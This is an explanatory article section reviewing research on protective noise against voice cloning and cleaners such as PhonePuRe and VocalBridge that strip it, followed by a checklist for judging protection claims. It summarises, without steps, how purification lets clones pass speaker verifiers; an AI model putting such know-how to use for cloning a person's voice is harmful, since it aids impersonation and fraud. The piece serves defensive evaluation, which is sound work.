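*VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) describes another cleaner designed to remove voice protection, which works on a compressed representation of the speech. According to Help Net Security's *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected*, it restored the speaker's identity well enough for clones to pass automated checks. This result supports the main finding of Fan and colleagues with a different method. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that PhonePuRe largely neutralises protective noise. It uses its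 own adversarial perturbations to prove that someone has stolen a speech model, and reports that these still work after the same cleaning. But a model's owner has an easier task than a speaker, because the owner has the original model's weights and can combine the results of 20 or 40 queries.

Some protections are designed to be harder to remove. *RoVo* (2025) alters an internal representation of the speech instead of adding noise to the waveform. The resulting distortions differ from the noise that speech enhancers learned to remove, and the protection reportedly survives enhancement. *SafeSpeech* (2025) reports resistance to denoising, data augmentation and cloners who fine-tune their model on clean speech. Both papers appeared shortly before *De-AntiFake*, so their results don't cover PhonePuRe. A cleaner that learns what natural speech looks like may remove unfamiliar distortions that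 a conventional enhancer leaves in.

*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) adds audible background sound that suits the scene, such as café noise, instead of an inaudible perturbation. Sang and Liu argue that faint perturbations are fragile because they sit in the quiet or high-frequency parts of a recording, which compression and noise reduction alter most. Audible background sound should survive compression better, but speech enhancers are trained to remove it. It also makes the recording noisier, which might be acceptable for a video diary but not for an audiobook.

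There is even less evidence for music protected against separation. In Takahashi and Mitsufuji's tests, noise that helps a separator kept most of its effect after MP3 compression, and harmful noise might do the same. But surviving compression is little evidence that the noise would survive a cleaner trained on music. Some separation systems already remove noise from the song first, so a test should start with those. It should also clean and separate the unprotected song, since a cleaner that removes cymbals or breath sounds will lower the separation score even without an attack.

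### Questions to ask about a protection claim

1. Did the test include cloning models that the protector had not used? Xu optimised Silence-the-Mimic on three open models and tried it on the commercial service ElevenLabs. Verifiers rejected 71.5% of the clones on average, whereas one of them had rejected more than 95% on three of the four models that the protector knew. AntiFake reached 81.8% on ElevenLabs, but with a PESQ score of 1.22, close to the bottom of the scale. The sound quality in the same test therefore matters as much as the rejection rate.

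2. How strong was the cleaning? Filters and rounding are only a first check. A convincing test uses a diffusion cleaner made for voice cloning, trained on the same kind of material, and reports the result for the best cleaner and not the average one. It also clones unprotected recordings after the same cleaning. If those clones fail too, the protection deserves no credit for it.

3. Did the files go through the compression that a real platform applies? A cloner who downloads a clip gets the compressed version and can then clean it, so the test should combine the two steps. Separate results for MP3 and for a purifier don't show what happens when one follows the other.

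4. Did people listen to the clones, or only verifiers? The two have disagreed widely in both directions, and the answer depends on whether the cloner wants to fool a bank's voice login or a relative on the phone. The number of attempts matters as well. If a verifier accepts 10% of clones and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will pass 65% of the time. Clones from the same recording tend to fail together, so the real figure is probably lower, but an average per clone still understates the risk from a patient cloner.

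5. Does the cloner have any unprotected recordings? A modern converter needs only a few seconds of speech, so one old interview or voicemail can be enough. Protecting every new recording therefore makes most sense for someone who has never published their voice.
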